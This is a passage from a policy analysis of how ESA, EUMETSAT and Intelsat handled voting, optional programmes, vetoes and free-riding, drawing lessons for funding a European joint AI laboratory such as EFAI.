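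A larger contribution gives a member no extra influence when EUMETSAT adopts a mandatory programme, because adoption requires a unanimous vote. In 1994 its members had to approve a new generation of Meteosat weather satellites, but three governments had agreed only in principle and had not completed the formalities. Waiting risked a gap in weather data, so according to Thiem all the members decided to start anyway and to review the matter if a formal approval did not arrive.

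### Intelsat: votes according to use

Intelsat was an international consortium that built and ran a global communications satellite system. It began under an interim agreement that took effect on 20 August 1964 (UK Foreign Office, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966). Members invested in the system and voted according to how much they used it. At first the founders estimated use from international telephone traffic.

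The United States started with 60.1% of the votes in Intelsat. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which proposes a similar structure for an international AI project, describes how the agreement both protected and limited American control. New members could together receive at most 17% of the votes, which kept the American share at or above 50.5%, so nothing could pass without American consent. However, fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so the Americans needed some European support. If the members had not agreed within 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including the budget and contracts. The European members could therefore delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice the members took most decisions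 unanimously.

Intelsat also distributed contracts in proportion to investment, but only when firms' prices and quality were competitive, a much weaker guarantee than ESA's minimum coefficient.

The permanent agreement, in force from 1973, ended the automatic American veto. Its voting rules are in *Article IX*, which Japan's space agency, JAXA, keeps online. A board of governors, each representing one member or a group of members, had to seek unanimity first. If that failed, a decision of substance could pass with the support of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, regardless of their share of the votes. No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, and any excess was divided equally among the others. A member with 40% could still block a proposal under the first rule, but under the second it needed at least three other governors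 to withhold their support.

The table applies each set of rules to the ten contributors in the Launcher Challenge, assuming that all ten vote. For Intelsat, it also assumes that each contributor has its own governor and a share of the votes equal to its share of the money.

| Rule | What a decision needs | Can Germany stop it alone? | Can the four smallest payers stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESA, new phase or early end | Seven states with two-thirds of the money | Yes | Yes |
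| ESA, yearly budget | Seven states | No | Yes |
| EUMETSAT, optional programme | Four states with two-thirds of the weighted votes | Depends on how the cap works | No |
| Intelsat from 1973 | Four states with two-thirds of the votes, or any seven states | No | No |

Of these rules, ESA's double majority makes proposals easiest to block, because each one has to pass two demanding tests. Under Intelsat's rule, passing one of two tests was enough. ESA can use the stricter rule partly because states that lose a vote on a new phase may carry on without the objectors. Intelsat had no equally simple option because it ran a single global system.

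Any system of weighted voting also needs a measure of each member's weight, and governments will bargain over it. Intelsat's estimates counted very long-distance domestic telephone calls as well as international ones. According to Forethought, this raised the American share by including calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. In an ESA optional programme, a state can raise its own weight by pledging more, if the other participants accept a contribution scale that departs from national income. A government that cares enough about a programme can therefore pay for a large enough share to veto the next phase, while an equally interested government with a small budget needs three or four allies.

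## Have optional programmes kept European space projects moving?

Optional programmes have kept European space projects moving when the other governments could do without the objector's money. Several have gone ahead over a member's objections, while a single reluctant government has held down the mandatory science budget for years at a time. Opting out has helped much less when the reluctant government was one of the two or three whose support a project needed.

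### The Hague, 1987

Ministers from ESA's thirteen member states met in The Hague on 9 and 10 November 1987 to decide on three large optional programmes. Ariane-5, a heavy rocket, would cost an estimated 3,496 million accounting units. Columbus, Europe's contribution to the space station that the United States was planning, would cost 3,713 million. Hermes, the French spaceplane, was the most expensive at 4,429 million. ESA (1988) published the shares that governments said they intended to pay:

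| State | Ariane-5 | Columbus | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 45% | 13.8% | 45% |
| West Germany | 22% | 38% | 30% |
| Italy | 15% | 25% | 12–15% |
| Belgium | 6% | 5% | 6.4% |
| Spain | 3% | 6% | 5% |
| Seven smaller states | about 8% | about 3% | about 5% |
| Britain | none | none | none |
| Total | about 99% | about 90% | over 100% |

Britain's minister, Kenneth Clarke, explained the blank row to Parliament two days later. He said the full set of proposals would have raised Britain's payments from about £110 million a year to more than £200 million (Hansard, 1987). His main objection was to Hermes, which he said would give Europe, at great expense, an ability the Americans had had for twenty years. He also disliked paying extra to make Ariane-5 safe enough to carry people.

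Clarke abstained on the resolution that approved the plan. He told Parliament that he was not trying to stop anyone else, and that France and West Germany were welcome to pay for Hermes if they wanted to. The other twelve governments voted for the resolution, and within about three months subscriptions to Ariane-5 had passed the 80% needed to start. If the three programmes had shared a single budget that needed every member's consent, as in ELDO, Clarke would have had to choose between paying for Hermes and blocking all three.

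The choice could also be changed. In 1988 Britain agreed to pay about 5% of the cost of Columbus, and in exchange took the lead on its polar platform, an Earth observation spacecraft that Clarke had shown interest in at The Hague. But Britain stayed out of Ariane-5, largely because of Hermes, and the rocket went on to launch satellites without Hermes. The journalist Tim Furniss reported that Ian Taylor, a later space minister, admitted that staying out had been a mistake.

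Britain could refuse to pay for Hermes, but it lost contracts and some influence by staying out, and it could not stop the programme from changing the agency. Clarke accepted that British firms would lose orders, and complained that France, by offering almost half the money, had put a crewed spaceplane at the centre of ESA's work. The fear was that Hermes would squeeze the telecommunications and Earth observation programmes that Britain did want.

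Hermes never flew. The participants should have decided by the end of 1990 whether to begin full development. Ministers who met in Munich in November 1991 agreed to review the direction of the programmes again late the next year (the British account is in Hansard). In November 1992 they turned Hermes into a technology programme, as ESA's *Hermes on Ariane 5 launcher* (1998) records. This left a three-year study of alternatives with the United States and Russia (Hansard, 1992). Britain's absence cannot explain this outcome, because the other governments had offered more than the whole cost. Optional participation got Hermes started quickly but could not make it affordable, and by 1992 Germany was also paying for reunification.

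### The science budget

At The Hague, Clarke objected to optional spending and also refused to endorse a rise of 5% a year above inflation in the mandatory science budget. The two objections had very different effects.

The ministers' resolution provided for the increase anyway, to 216.7 million accounting units by 1992. But the Council still had to set the five-year level of resources by unanimous vote. In March 1988 a British minister told Parliament that Britain had not agreed to more money for 1990 to 1994 and that ESA would probably have to change its science plans (Hansard, 1988). Hansard's *European Space Agency* shows that the government was still reviewing its contribution in October. By then the other governments had been developing Ariane-5 for most of a year.

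Britain eventually gave way. The 5% annual increase had begun with a ministerial meeting in Rome in January 1985, and ESA's *Ministerial Council, Rome, 1985* notes that members extended it for another five years. In this case the veto delayed a decision but did not prevent it. The delay did not leave ESA without a science budget, because the agreed funding ran to the end of 1989.

The Rome agreement had itself ended a much longer freeze. Roger Bonnet, ESA's science director for many years, writes in *European Space Science* that the minimum of 27 million accounting units a year that members set in 1971 became in practice a ceiling, which they did not raise until 1985. The budget had reached 127 million by 1984, so Bonnet presumably means that it had not grown in real terms. The Rome ministers agreed to raise it to 162 million by 1989 at constant prices (Hansard (1985)), an increase of 5%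 a year for five years.

The rest of the agency grew much faster in those years. According to a history published by ESA, the agency managed 342.4 million accounting units in 1975, compared with 122.1 million for ESRO in 1973. Governments had started several of the largest optional programmes at nearly the same time, each with its own budget and contributing states.

Britain used its position again in 1995, this time to get a cut. Its research council for astronomy and particle physics was paying ESA about £40 million a year and had only £10 million left for space science at home, including the instruments British scientists built for ESA's satellites. Before ministers met in Toulouse that October, Times Higher Education reported that Britain alone was demanding a 25% cut over five years. France, Switzerland and the Netherlands wanted no change, and ESA was prepared to consider a cut less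 than half that size.

On 19 October the ministers unanimously fixed the science budget at 347 million accounting units a year from 1996 to 2000, with compensation only for inflation above 3% (Hansard, 1995). After five years of 3% inflation, a fixed sum buys about 14% less. Britain had therefore obtained more than half of the cut it wanted, and more than ESA had been willing to consider. According to Times Higher Education's *Ministers agree to slash space budget* (1995), the deal owed much to British insistence.

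A veto can produce a cut, even though the other members can refuse it, because the old funding level expires. The government that cares least about the programme has the least to lose if members fail to agree on a new level. The others can hold out for more money only if they are willing to risk the missions they want.

Science did badly at several later meetings. In May 1999 members agreed 1.46 billion euros for 1999 to 2002, 21% less than ESA's director general had requested, according to Physics World's *ESA tightens its belt* (1999). On another occasion ESA withdrew a proposal to raise science spending by 20% over three years after some members resisted. De Selding's *ESA trims proposed science budget increase* pointed out that the increase would only have let the budget catch up with the growth of members' economies. De Selding also wrote that science came away with "crumbs" from the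 ministerial meeting of November 2022. *European Space Agency science gets the short end again*, by the same journalist, explained that compulsory funding gives the most reluctant government a veto over the rest.

The 2025 meeting in Bremen went better. All 23 members agreed to raise the science budget by 3.5% a year above inflation until 2028, which brings it to 3,787 million euros over five years (ESA's *Funding boost unlocks future space science programme* (2025)). Three such increases add up to about 11%. Unanimity can therefore still allow growth, though in this case it took a year in which members funded every kind of space spending generously.

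### When a project needs its largest payers

The Hague was an easy test of the right to stay out, because Britain's expected share of Ariane-5 was only about 3%, as Clarke told Parliament. Intended contributions came to about 99% of the cost, and development could not begin below 80%. The total would have been about 84% without Italy, 77% without West Germany and 54% without France. Either West Germany or France could therefore have stopped development from starting by declining to subscribe, unless the others had agreed to pay more.

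A refusal of this kind is in effect a veto, as in the satellite example when the other four states could not afford to build without the fifth. It is weaker than a formal veto, because the remaining states can try to get round it by raising their own shares or choosing a cheaper design, and the state that refuses also gives up the contracts.

France and Germany held each other up in this way between 2012 and 2014. Ariane 5 faced cheaper competitors, above all the American company SpaceX. Germany wanted to finish Ariane 5 ME, an improved version with a new upper stage that German industry would build. France wanted to skip it and go straight to Ariane 6, a new and cheaper rocket. Neither government could make the other pay for its preferred rocket, and neither wanted to pay for one alone.

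When ministers met in Naples in November 2012, they put off choosing between Ariane 5 ME and Ariane 6 for two years. In the meantime they funded continued work on Ariane 5 ME and detailed studies of Ariane 6. In Luxembourg, on 2 December 2014, they chose Ariane 6 and dropped Ariane 5 ME, although the upper-stage engine from Ariane 5 ME carried over to the new rocket.

No state cast a veto in those two years, and every state was free to stay out. That freedom did not help, because the two governments disagreed about which rocket to build and Europe could afford only one. The delay had some technical benefit. ESA had chosen a design in 2013 that relied mainly on solid-fuel motors, and in 2014 the manufacturers, Airbus and Safran, proposed a different one, which became the basis of the rocket ministers approved. Ariane 6 first flew in July 2024, four years later than planned, but most of that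 delay arose after the decision, so the dispute does not explain all of it.

### Trading one programme for another

Governments usually break a deadlock over one programme by negotiating over several at once. Suppose France and Germany are considering a rocket and a laboratory, each costing 100 million euros, split equally. The rocket is worth 80 million to France and 35 million to Germany, and the laboratory is worth the reverse. If they decide on the rocket separately, France would gain 30 million and Germany would lose 15 million, so Germany stays out. France will not pay 100 million alone for something worth 80 million, so the rocket is not built. The laboratory is not built either, for the same reason with the roles reversed. If each country agrees to join the other's project, both are built and each country gains 15 million.

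The governments at The Hague had arranged their contributions in much the same way. France led Ariane-5 and Hermes, West Germany led Columbus, and each paid a substantial share of the cost of what the other wanted, as their predecessors had in the 1973 package deal. The ministers also made the package attractive to states that led none of the programmes. They recommended that every participant in an optional programme have a return coefficient above 0.9 in that programme, and they adjusted the first contributions to the three new programmes to compensate states whose firms had received too little work by the end of 1987.

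The trade has two drawbacks. One is that a weak project can pass because it is tied to a strong one. In the example, suppose the rocket is worth only 15 million to Germany, so that the two countries together value it at 95 million, less than its price. If the laboratory is worth 100 million to Germany, Germany still gains 15 million from the package and will sign. Hermes may have benefited from something similar. Clarke noted that the West German government was backing the spaceplane while insisting that it should cost 20% less.

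The other drawback is that a disagreement about one programme can delay the rest. The argument over Ariane from 2012 to 2014 became tied to the cost of the International Space Station. Germany paid the largest European share of that cost and wanted France to contribute more. Funding for the station could be held up by a decision about rocket engines, even when a finance minister had no objection to the station itself.

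France and Germany struck a similar bargain in Seville on 6 November 2023, this time with Italy as well. Europe's Ariane 5 launcher had made its last flight that July, Ariane 6 had yet to fly, and the smaller Vega C, built by the Italian firm Avio, had been grounded since a failure in December 2022. The manufacturers of Ariane 6 wanted more public money to operate it. France supported them, while Germany was reluctant to subsidise one supplier indefinitely and wanted new companies to compete. Italy wanted Avio to be able to sell Vega C itself instead of through the French company Arianespace.

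France, Germany and Italy each got what they most wanted. Ministers agreed to support Ariane 6 with up to 340 million euros a year and Vega C with up to 21 million, to let Avio take over sales of Vega C, and to have ESA open a competition for new launchers. The competition became the European Launcher Challenge, to which Germany later pledged more than any other state. The deal kept Ariane 6 going, but it also shows that states can end up paying for projects they don't particularly want. Germany had little enthusiasm for the subsidy but agreed to pay part of it in return for a competition that its own firms expected to do well in.

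### Bremen and Rome

The system is in good health by the crudest measure, how much money governments offer. In Bremen in November 2025, they pledged nearly 22.1 billion euros for 2026 to 2028, the largest sum in ESA's history, according to *Europe passes record-breaking space budget while NASA hit with deep cuts*. SpacePolicyOnline's *ESA Member States Pledge Record Level of Funding* (2025) put the increase over the 2022 meeting at 32%, or 17% after inflation. That total includes the mandatory activities and conceals large differences between programmes, some of which fell well short of their proposed funding. It also reflects the war in Ukraine and doubts about American reliability as much as it reflects voting rules.

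Ministers are due to hold an extra meeting on space exploration in Rome on 15 December 2026, between the regular ones of 2025 and 2028. In September the member states endorsed a call for a European presence in low Earth orbit after the International Space Station and a stronger role on and around the Moon (ESA, *A call to boost European space exploration*, 2026). The member states will take the main financial decisions in 2028, and until then ESA can begin preparatory work only within existing budgets, according to ESA (2026).

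ESA is therefore asking for permission to move money instead of asking for more. *ESA to Redirect €260M From Existing Programmes to Fund New Exploration Projects* (Parsonson, 2026) reports that the 260 million euros would come from three exploration programmes in which American decisions had freed up resources. Some of it would go to European crew transport (Kriening, 2026, *The €260 Million Decision Facing Europe in Rome*), which was also the purpose of Hermes. The 260 million is about 9% of what states pledged in Bremen to ESA's main exploration programme.

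The right to stay out is of limited use here, because governments have already committed the money. According to ESA, when some states moved contributions between programmes in Bremen, participants in both programmes had to approve the transfer where necessary. If the same practice applies in Rome, a government whose firms were going to do the original work will have a say in whether the money leaves. Germany and Italy provided 58% of the exploration pledges in Bremen, so the plan seems unlikely to succeed if both oppose it. No voting rule in Europe could have protected the three programmes from the decisions in Washington that disrupted them.

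### How fair is the comparison?

Optional programmes grow while science stagnates, and the voting rule surely explains part of the difference, because states can stay out of optional programmes but not out of science. In 1987 and 1988 one government made two objections at the same meeting. The project it could leave went ahead, while the budget it had to share was delayed.

But science and rockets also appeal to different ministries for different reasons. Clarke argued about markets and contracts whether he was defending Ariane and satellites or attacking them. Space science had to compete with other research for money, and the chairman of Britain's research council, who went to The Hague with Clarke, would not have spent an extra £10 million on space even if it had been available. A majority vote might have raised the science budget faster, but probably not as fast as spending on launchers.

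The optional programmes may even have made the science budget harder to raise. A government with limited money for space can put it into a programme it has chosen, with contracts for its own firms more or less assured, or into a common budget whose content a majority decides. Science accounted for only about 11% of ESA's spending in 1987, and de Selding puts the voluntary share today at more than 80%.

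ESA's science programme kept choosing new missions despite slow budget growth. Even during the long freeze, it selected Giotto, which flew past Halley's Comet, and Hipparcos, which measured the positions of stars. From 1985 its science plan gave researchers and companies up to twenty years' notice of the largest missions. Bonnet credited the plan's fixed budget with forcing scientists to limit their ambitions and managers to become more efficient. Hermes had far more money but lasted only five years as a development programme. For a project that takes fifteen years, a modest budget that nobody can easily leave may be more useful than a large one that depends on continued support from two or three finance ministries.

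The record also leaves out projects that never reached a vote. ESA's staff talk to governments for months before a ministerial meeting, and a proposal that the large contributors dislike is likely to be dropped or scaled back before any government has to refuse it in public. Clarke gave the example of Hotol, a reusable spaceplane that British companies wanted to build. It was not on the agenda at The Hague because France and West Germany saw it as a competitor to Hermes and would not have supported it.

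## Which programmes go short when states may opt out?

In Bremen in November 2025, governments offered ESA 99% of the money it had asked for. Yet some programmes got less than half of their budgets, while the European Launcher Challenge got about twice what ESA had requested. Each government chooses programmes with its own firms and priorities in mind, and nobody has to ensure that the combined contributions match each programme's budget. This matters most for work that helps every member, such as clearing debris from orbit, because a state can decline to pay and still benefit.

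### Where the money fell short

The table shows some of the widest gaps in ESA's final subscription tables of 1 December 2025. The two programmes at the bottom did better. Amounts are in million euros, some at 2019 or 2022 prices, so the percentages are easier to compare than the sums.

| Programme | Financial envelope | Pledged | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrades to Ariane 6 | 304.40 | 145.94 | 48% |
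| Upgrades to P120C, the solid motor of Ariane 6 and Vega C | 68.49 | 33.82 | 49% |
| Preparatory work on future telecommunications | 40.00 | 20.26 | 51% |
| New engine for the Vega rocket | 261.53 | 160.79 | 61% |
| Secure communications, newest part | 550.00 | 355.25 | 65% |
| Moonlight | 393.32 | 305.06 | 78% |
| Exploration | 3,773.00 | 2,975.69 | 79% |
| FutureEO (Earth science) | 1,904.00 | 1,799.94 | 95% |
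| Space Safety Programme | 955.26 | 955.26 | 100% |

Exploration, which covers low Earth orbit, the Moon and Mars, had the largest shortfall in euros, at 797 million. Josef Aschbacher, ESA's director general, told reporters that the agency usually gets 90–93% of what it requests, according to SpacePolicyOnline. ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at CM22* (2022) shows that exploration reached 91% at the previous meeting. This time ESA asked for 793 million more than in 2022, but states offered only 268 million more. Germany and Italy raised their pledges, while France cut its pledge from 515.5 million to 342 million and Britain from 254 million to 157.3 million.

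A shortfall does not necessarily stop a programme. After the 2022 meeting, ESA consulted the participating States and identified 100 million euros of exploration work that it could postpone or drop. European Spaceflight's *Exploration and the UK Emerge as the Biggest Losers of CM25* (2025) reports that Aschbacher planned to respond similarly after Bremen, by revising the spending plan and then holding talks with the member states. How much ESA can rearrange depends partly on how tightly governments have earmarked their money. Italy and France assigned all of their exploration pledges to particular areas, whereas Germany assigned only 60 million of its 885 million euros.

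Governments covered nearly all of the 1,024 million euros that ESA wanted for operating Ariane 6, but less than half of what it wanted for upgrades. France offered 536.6 million euros for operations and 40.67 million for upgrades. Keeping Europe's only heavy rocket flying was more urgent than improving it.

Moonlight did worse than its 78% suggests, because the figure of 305.06 million includes pledges from earlier years. The programme will put five satellites around the Moon, one for communications and four for navigation, so that each lunar mission does not have to bring its own system. ESA's *Connectivity and Secure Communications programmes receive €2.1 billion at CM25* (2025) puts the new money at 176 million. Rymdstyrelsen's *Sveriges bidrag i detalj*, a list from Sweden's space agency, shows that ESA appears to have first proposed 299.2 million for Moonlight, so new pledges covered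 roughly 60% of the request. Moonlight continues, but the participating States decided against a new element called ASSIGN, for which the Swedish list shows 36.7 million.

### Thresholds and surpluses

Some Declarations still require a minimum level of pledges before work can start, as the one for Ariane-5 did. In 2025 the minimum was 80% of the envelope for ESA's part of Copernicus and for two parts of FutureNAV, a satellite navigation programme, and 60% for a third part of FutureNAV, a set of demonstration projects. All four easily exceeded their minimums. Most other programmes had none, so the Ariane 6 upgrades could presumably go ahead on a smaller scale with 48% of their budget.

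Thresholds make most sense for projects like satellites, which can't fly if they are only half funded, and less for technology studies, where half the money pays for about half the studies. A threshold also gives hesitant governments a reason to pay. Suppose a programme needs 80 million euros to start and has pledges of 75 million. A government considering a pledge of 5 million knows that its money will decide whether the programme happens. Without a threshold, the same 5 million would only make the programme slightly bigger, and the government might be tempted to leave that to someone else. *A big win for European space* (The Space Review, 2025) describes ministers pledging in several rounds and negotiating in between, which gives them time to respond when a programme is close to its threshold.

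Participating states can also lower a programme's threshold. Those in Moonlight cut theirs to 67% during the 2022 ministerial meeting. That let the programme continue, but a government that expects its partners to lower the threshold has less reason to contribute the last few million.

When a programme attracts too much money, the surplus stays there, because no rule moves it to programmes that are short. Besides InCubed, the only programme in Bremen to go beyond the automatic 20% increase was the first phase of an Earth observation programme for security, which got 166.63 million euros against an envelope of 100 million. Its Declaration has its own procedure for handling the excess. ESA's overall shortfall in Bremen was only about 187 million euros, although exploration alone was 797 million short, so other programmes together must have received at least 600 million more than ESA asked for.

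This makes the subscription tables easy to misread. ESA lists the Launcher Challenge with an envelope of 902.16 million euros and pledges of 902.16 million, as if states had pledged exactly what ESA had requested. Readers need to know the original request to judge how well a programme did.

### Free-riding

A free-rider benefits from something and leaves others to pay for it. Suppose the five states in the satellite example consider a mission to remove dangerous debris. It costs 100 million euros and is worth 30 million to each state, whether or not that state pays. If all five join, each pays 20 million and gains 10 million. If one stays out, it gains the full 30 million, while the other four pay 25 million each and gain 5 million. If two stay out, the other three would each have to pay 33.3 million for a mission worth 30 million to each of them. They cancel it, and the five states lose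 a mission worth 150 million in total.

The mission can therefore survive one free-rider, but every state would like to be that one, so each has a reason to wait and see who else pays. The satellite example lacked this temptation because the state that stayed out got nothing.

Geographical return helps here, since only states that pay get contracts. Suppose each government values work for its own firms at 40% of what it pays. Three states could then share the whole cost and still gain 10 million each, so the mission would go ahead even if two states stayed out. A state would still gain more by staying out than by joining, but opt-outs would be much less likely to stop the mission.

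ESA's staff appeal to this motive openly. Verspieren (2025) presented a mission called Ramses in *ESA Space Safety Programme*, a briefing for Belgium two months before the Bremen meeting. The spacecraft will accompany the asteroid Apophis as it passes very close to Earth in 2029 and measure the effects of Earth's gravity on it, which could help anyone who has to deflect an asteroid. The briefing also offered Belgium "a large industrial package" for under 20 million euros, or under 15 million if Japan supplied its H3 rocket, and listed the on-board computer, software and other equipment that would come from Belgium. Belgium pledged 15 million, more than any state except Italy and Germany. In Bremen the French minister, Philippe Baptiste, called for ESA to give up geographical return, which would remove one of the better selling points of missions like Ramses.

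### Three projects that lost money

Luxembourg moved 23.68 million euros from ADRIOS, ESA's work on debris removal and satellite servicing, to optical and quantum communications. It then pledged nothing to the new period of the Space Safety Programme, which includes ADRIOS. This looks like free-riding, because Luxembourg will still benefit from cleaner orbits.

A less damning explanation is that Luxembourg was concentrating on telecommunications, an industry it seems to have cared about, though debris removal loses the money either way. Luxembourg also moved smaller sums into telecommunications from Moonlight and from a general technology programme, and it is the largest contributor to EAGLE-1, one of the quantum communications projects that received the ADRIOS money. ADRIOS is not purely a shared good either. One of its missions, RISE, will take over the steering of a satellite to extend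 its life, and D-Orbit, the Italian company that leads it, wants to turn this into a commercial service.

TRUTHS was a British-led climate mission. According to ESA's *A benchmark for climate data*, it would have measured the sunlight reaching Earth and the light reflected back accurately enough for the operators of other satellites to correct their own readings against it. Space4Climate's *TRUTHS Mission Explainer* (2024) argued that future satellites could then do without their own calibration systems, making them cheaper. Countries that had paid nothing towards TRUTHS would have shared in that saving.

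TRUTHS needed 227 million euros. States had pledged 32.4 million before the 2022 ministerial meeting and added 168.53 million there, for a total of 200.93 million, which passed the mission's 80% threshold. But Britain provided 177.55 million of the total, the other five participants covered about 10% of the cost, and France, Germany and Italy provided nothing. ESA left the mission out of its proposal for Bremen, according to Wall's *ESA Drops Truths Mission from Funding Plan*. Britain withdrew its funding at the end of 2025, and ESA suspended the mission. The World Meteorological Organization's database entry, *Satellite*, now lists it as cancelled.

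Britain had made 88% of the pledges to TRUTHS, so it was hardly a free-rider. The larger states that left the mission to Britain fit that description better, though they may simply have had other priorities. Britain moved 77.76 million euros (at 2019 prices) from TRUTHS to other Earth observation work, as Spatial Source's *UK commits an extra £120m for Earth observation* (2025) also noted. Most of it went to FutureEO, which pays for climate science among much else (Floberghagen, *ESA's FutureEO post-CM25*, 2026), so Britain did not abandon climate research. However, the transfers made up 83.5 million of the 90 million that Britain pledged to FutureEO in Bremen, so the pledge contained very little new money. It was also below the 110 million that Britain had pledged in 2022.

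ESA's ministers did not provide enough money for the Asteroid Impact Mission (AIM) in December 2016. NASA planned to crash a spacecraft called DART into a small asteroid to see whether this would change its path, and AIM would have studied the collision at close range. Ministers funded a revised mission, Hera, in 2019, and it launched in October 2024. DART had hit its target in September 2022, and ESA expected Hera to arrive in November 2026. The 2016 shortfall thus delayed the detailed measurements by about four years, but the test still went ahead because the United States was willing to pay for DART alone.

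### The Space Safety Programme

Free-riding does not seem to be a general problem in optional programmes. The Space Safety Programme should be especially prone to it, because debris, asteroids and solar storms threaten satellites regardless of who owns them. Yet 22 states, including Canada and Slovakia, pledged 955.26 million euros to the programme in Bremen. Luxembourg, Romania and Slovenia were the only member states to pledge nothing.

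The 100% in ESA's table doesn't show whether pledges met the original request, because ESA adjusted the envelope to match them. The request therefore has to be estimated. Rymdstyrelsen lists 1,012 million euros for Space Safety, but its figures seem to include expected inflation, since it also lists exploration at 4,102.6 million, compared with 3,773 million in ESA's tables. Scaling the Space Safety figure down in the same proportion gives a request of about 931 million, so states offered about 3% more than ESA had asked for. ESA's *Boost in funding expands Space Safety programme* (2025) also describes the pledges as higher than the request, and the budget as 30% larger than before.

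The same method gives a rough idea of how each part did, again in million euros:

| Part of the programme | Estimated request | Pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmic (technology, services and small missions) | 244 | 276 |
| Vigil (warning of solar storms) | 284 | 275 |
| Ramses (asteroid Apophis) | 213 | 196 |
| ADRIOS (debris removal and servicing) | 189 | 169 |
| Not yet assigned | none | 39 |

All three large missions appear to have fallen slightly short, while Cosmic, which ESA can divide into many small contracts, received more than it needed. The differences are modest, the unassigned money can fill most of the gaps, and ESA considers all its plans covered. Vigil may be more exposed than it looks from the totals, because Britain is paying 48% of the new money for it and could seriously damage it too by changing its mind.

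Across ESA, whether a project's benefits are shared is a poor predictor of its funding. The worst shortfalls in Bremen were in rocket upgrades, which largely benefit particular companies and countries, while FutureEO, whose benefits are shared more widely, went from 77% of its request in 2022 to 95% in 2025. ESA's telecommunications programme, however, offers a fairly clean comparison that points the other way. Its general preparatory work got half of the 40 million euros requested, while its support for the competitiveness of individual firms got 455 million, although Rymdstyrelsen had listed a budget of only 163 million.

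The tables also leave out projects that failed earlier, such as TRUTHS, which does not count as a shortfall in 2025 because ESA had already dropped it. A full subscription means only that governments gave what ESA thought it could ask for, which may be less than the work is worth. The whole Space Safety Programme is about 4% of the Bremen total.

Governments will pay for shared work under an optional system, particularly when it comes with contracts and several of them care about it. But nothing obliges them to continue, and a project that depends mainly on one government, as TRUTHS did, can collapse within three years of passing its threshold.

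### Paying for shared safety work

Safety work that has to continue year after year is better placed in the mandatory part of a joint venture. No government can move its share of ESA's mandatory science budget to something its own industry prefers, as Luxembourg did with its ADRIOS money, and a state that wants to stop paying has to leave the agency. In a joint AI venture, tests for dangerous capabilities or a shared record of accidents would be natural candidates for mandatory funding, since members would benefit from them even if they had no part in building the models.

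The drawback of compulsory funding is that states must agree unanimously on the amount. Governments are unlikely to accept a compulsory payment that their partners can raise against their will, and Britain and France took this position in 1961. The result will probably be a steady but modest sum. After a favourable meeting, ESA's science budget is growing by 3.5% a year above inflation, while the optional Space Safety Programme grew by 30% in a single increase.

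Members could combine mandatory and optional funding. The mandatory budget would pay for the minimum that must never lapse, and governments with more money or more interested firms could add larger projects as optional programmes. A majority would decide how to spend the mandatory budget, so no single member could block a test it disliked. One member could still hold down the size of that budget, as Britain did with science in 1995. The founders could limit this power with a clause, absent from ESA's Convention, that keeps the budget at its old level, adjusted for inflation, until everyone agrees on a new one.

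## How could optional participation work in a joint AI venture?

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched a joint AI laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), with the European Commission's support. The other twenty members of the European Union were not among the founders. The seven governments can still decide how much of ESA's model to adopt.

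### The European Future AI Initiative

EFAI will be an open, non-profit laboratory, according to the French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). It is meant for research that takes too long for venture capital and needs more computing power and engineering than universities have. It starts with more than 1 billion euros, most of which is presumably the 800 million euros that private partners have promised over five years. These partners include AMD, an American chipmaker, and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns Lidl.

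The governments plan to contribute 100 million GPU hours a year on public computers for five years. A GPU is the kind of chip that developers use to train AI models. A year has 8,760 hours, so the allocation equals about 11,400 chips running continuously. The largest American companies have many times that number.

EFAI may therefore not be a frontier project in the sense of matching the most capable models. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes it as a laboratory for frontier models and gives the second quarter of 2027 as its expected start. The Élysée puts more weight on finding new methods that go beyond large language models. The laboratory's advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS (Benchmark.pl, *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom*, 2026).

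EFAI will be a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal body that EU states can use for joint digital projects. The European Commission's *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC)* explains that at least three states must apply, the Commission then sets up the body by a decision, and the founders write its governance into the statutes. When EFAI was launched, the Commission had not yet taken that decision, though it promised to speed up approval. No rules on votes, entry or exit were in force.

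Two existing consortia suggest what to expect. France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, all now in EFAI, founded one for open digital tools in October 2025. EFAI's other two founders, Finland and Poland, joined that consortium only as observers, as did several other states and the Belgian region of Flanders. Any EU state may still join (NGI Commons' *Digital Commons EDIC takes shape with more countries, director and first projects* (2026)). The founders approved the consortium's director unanimously, but unanimity may not have been required. When the European Commission (2026) set up a consortium for cybersecurity skills, it published the essential elements of the statutes as an annex to its decision. EFAI's rules should become public in the same way.

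EFAI makes participation optional for the organisation as a whole, as ELDO did. A government that supports six of its projects and opposes the seventh must either join the whole organisation or stay out, and if it joins, it will be bound by whatever voting rule the founders choose. Europe's other AI schemes work similarly. Krempl (2026), in *Europe’s billion-euro offensive*, reported that 19 EU countries are taking part in a project for industrial AI worth more than 10 billion euros. European governments can therefore already choose which AI projects to join, but the projects are spread over separate organisations with different members. Bringing them into one organisation, as ESA did for space, would allow governments to trade support for one project against support for another, and to pay for security and testing once instead of several times.

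### One laboratory or many programmes

Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, two founders of the European research network CLAIRE, have argued for a single treaty body modelled on CERN. All members would pay for one laboratory rather than choose which programmes to fund, and its scientific leaders would decide what to work on.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, has worked out a design along these lines. CFG's *CERN for AI* proposes one site for researchers and one to five separate computing centres. The project would be open to like-minded countries outside the EU, and participating governments and businesses would share the benefits. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* applies some of the same ideas to the European Frontier AI Initiative, a Franco-German project with the Commission that appears to have become EFAI. The paper recommends moving away from consensus decisions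 and cites earlier European ventures as warnings.

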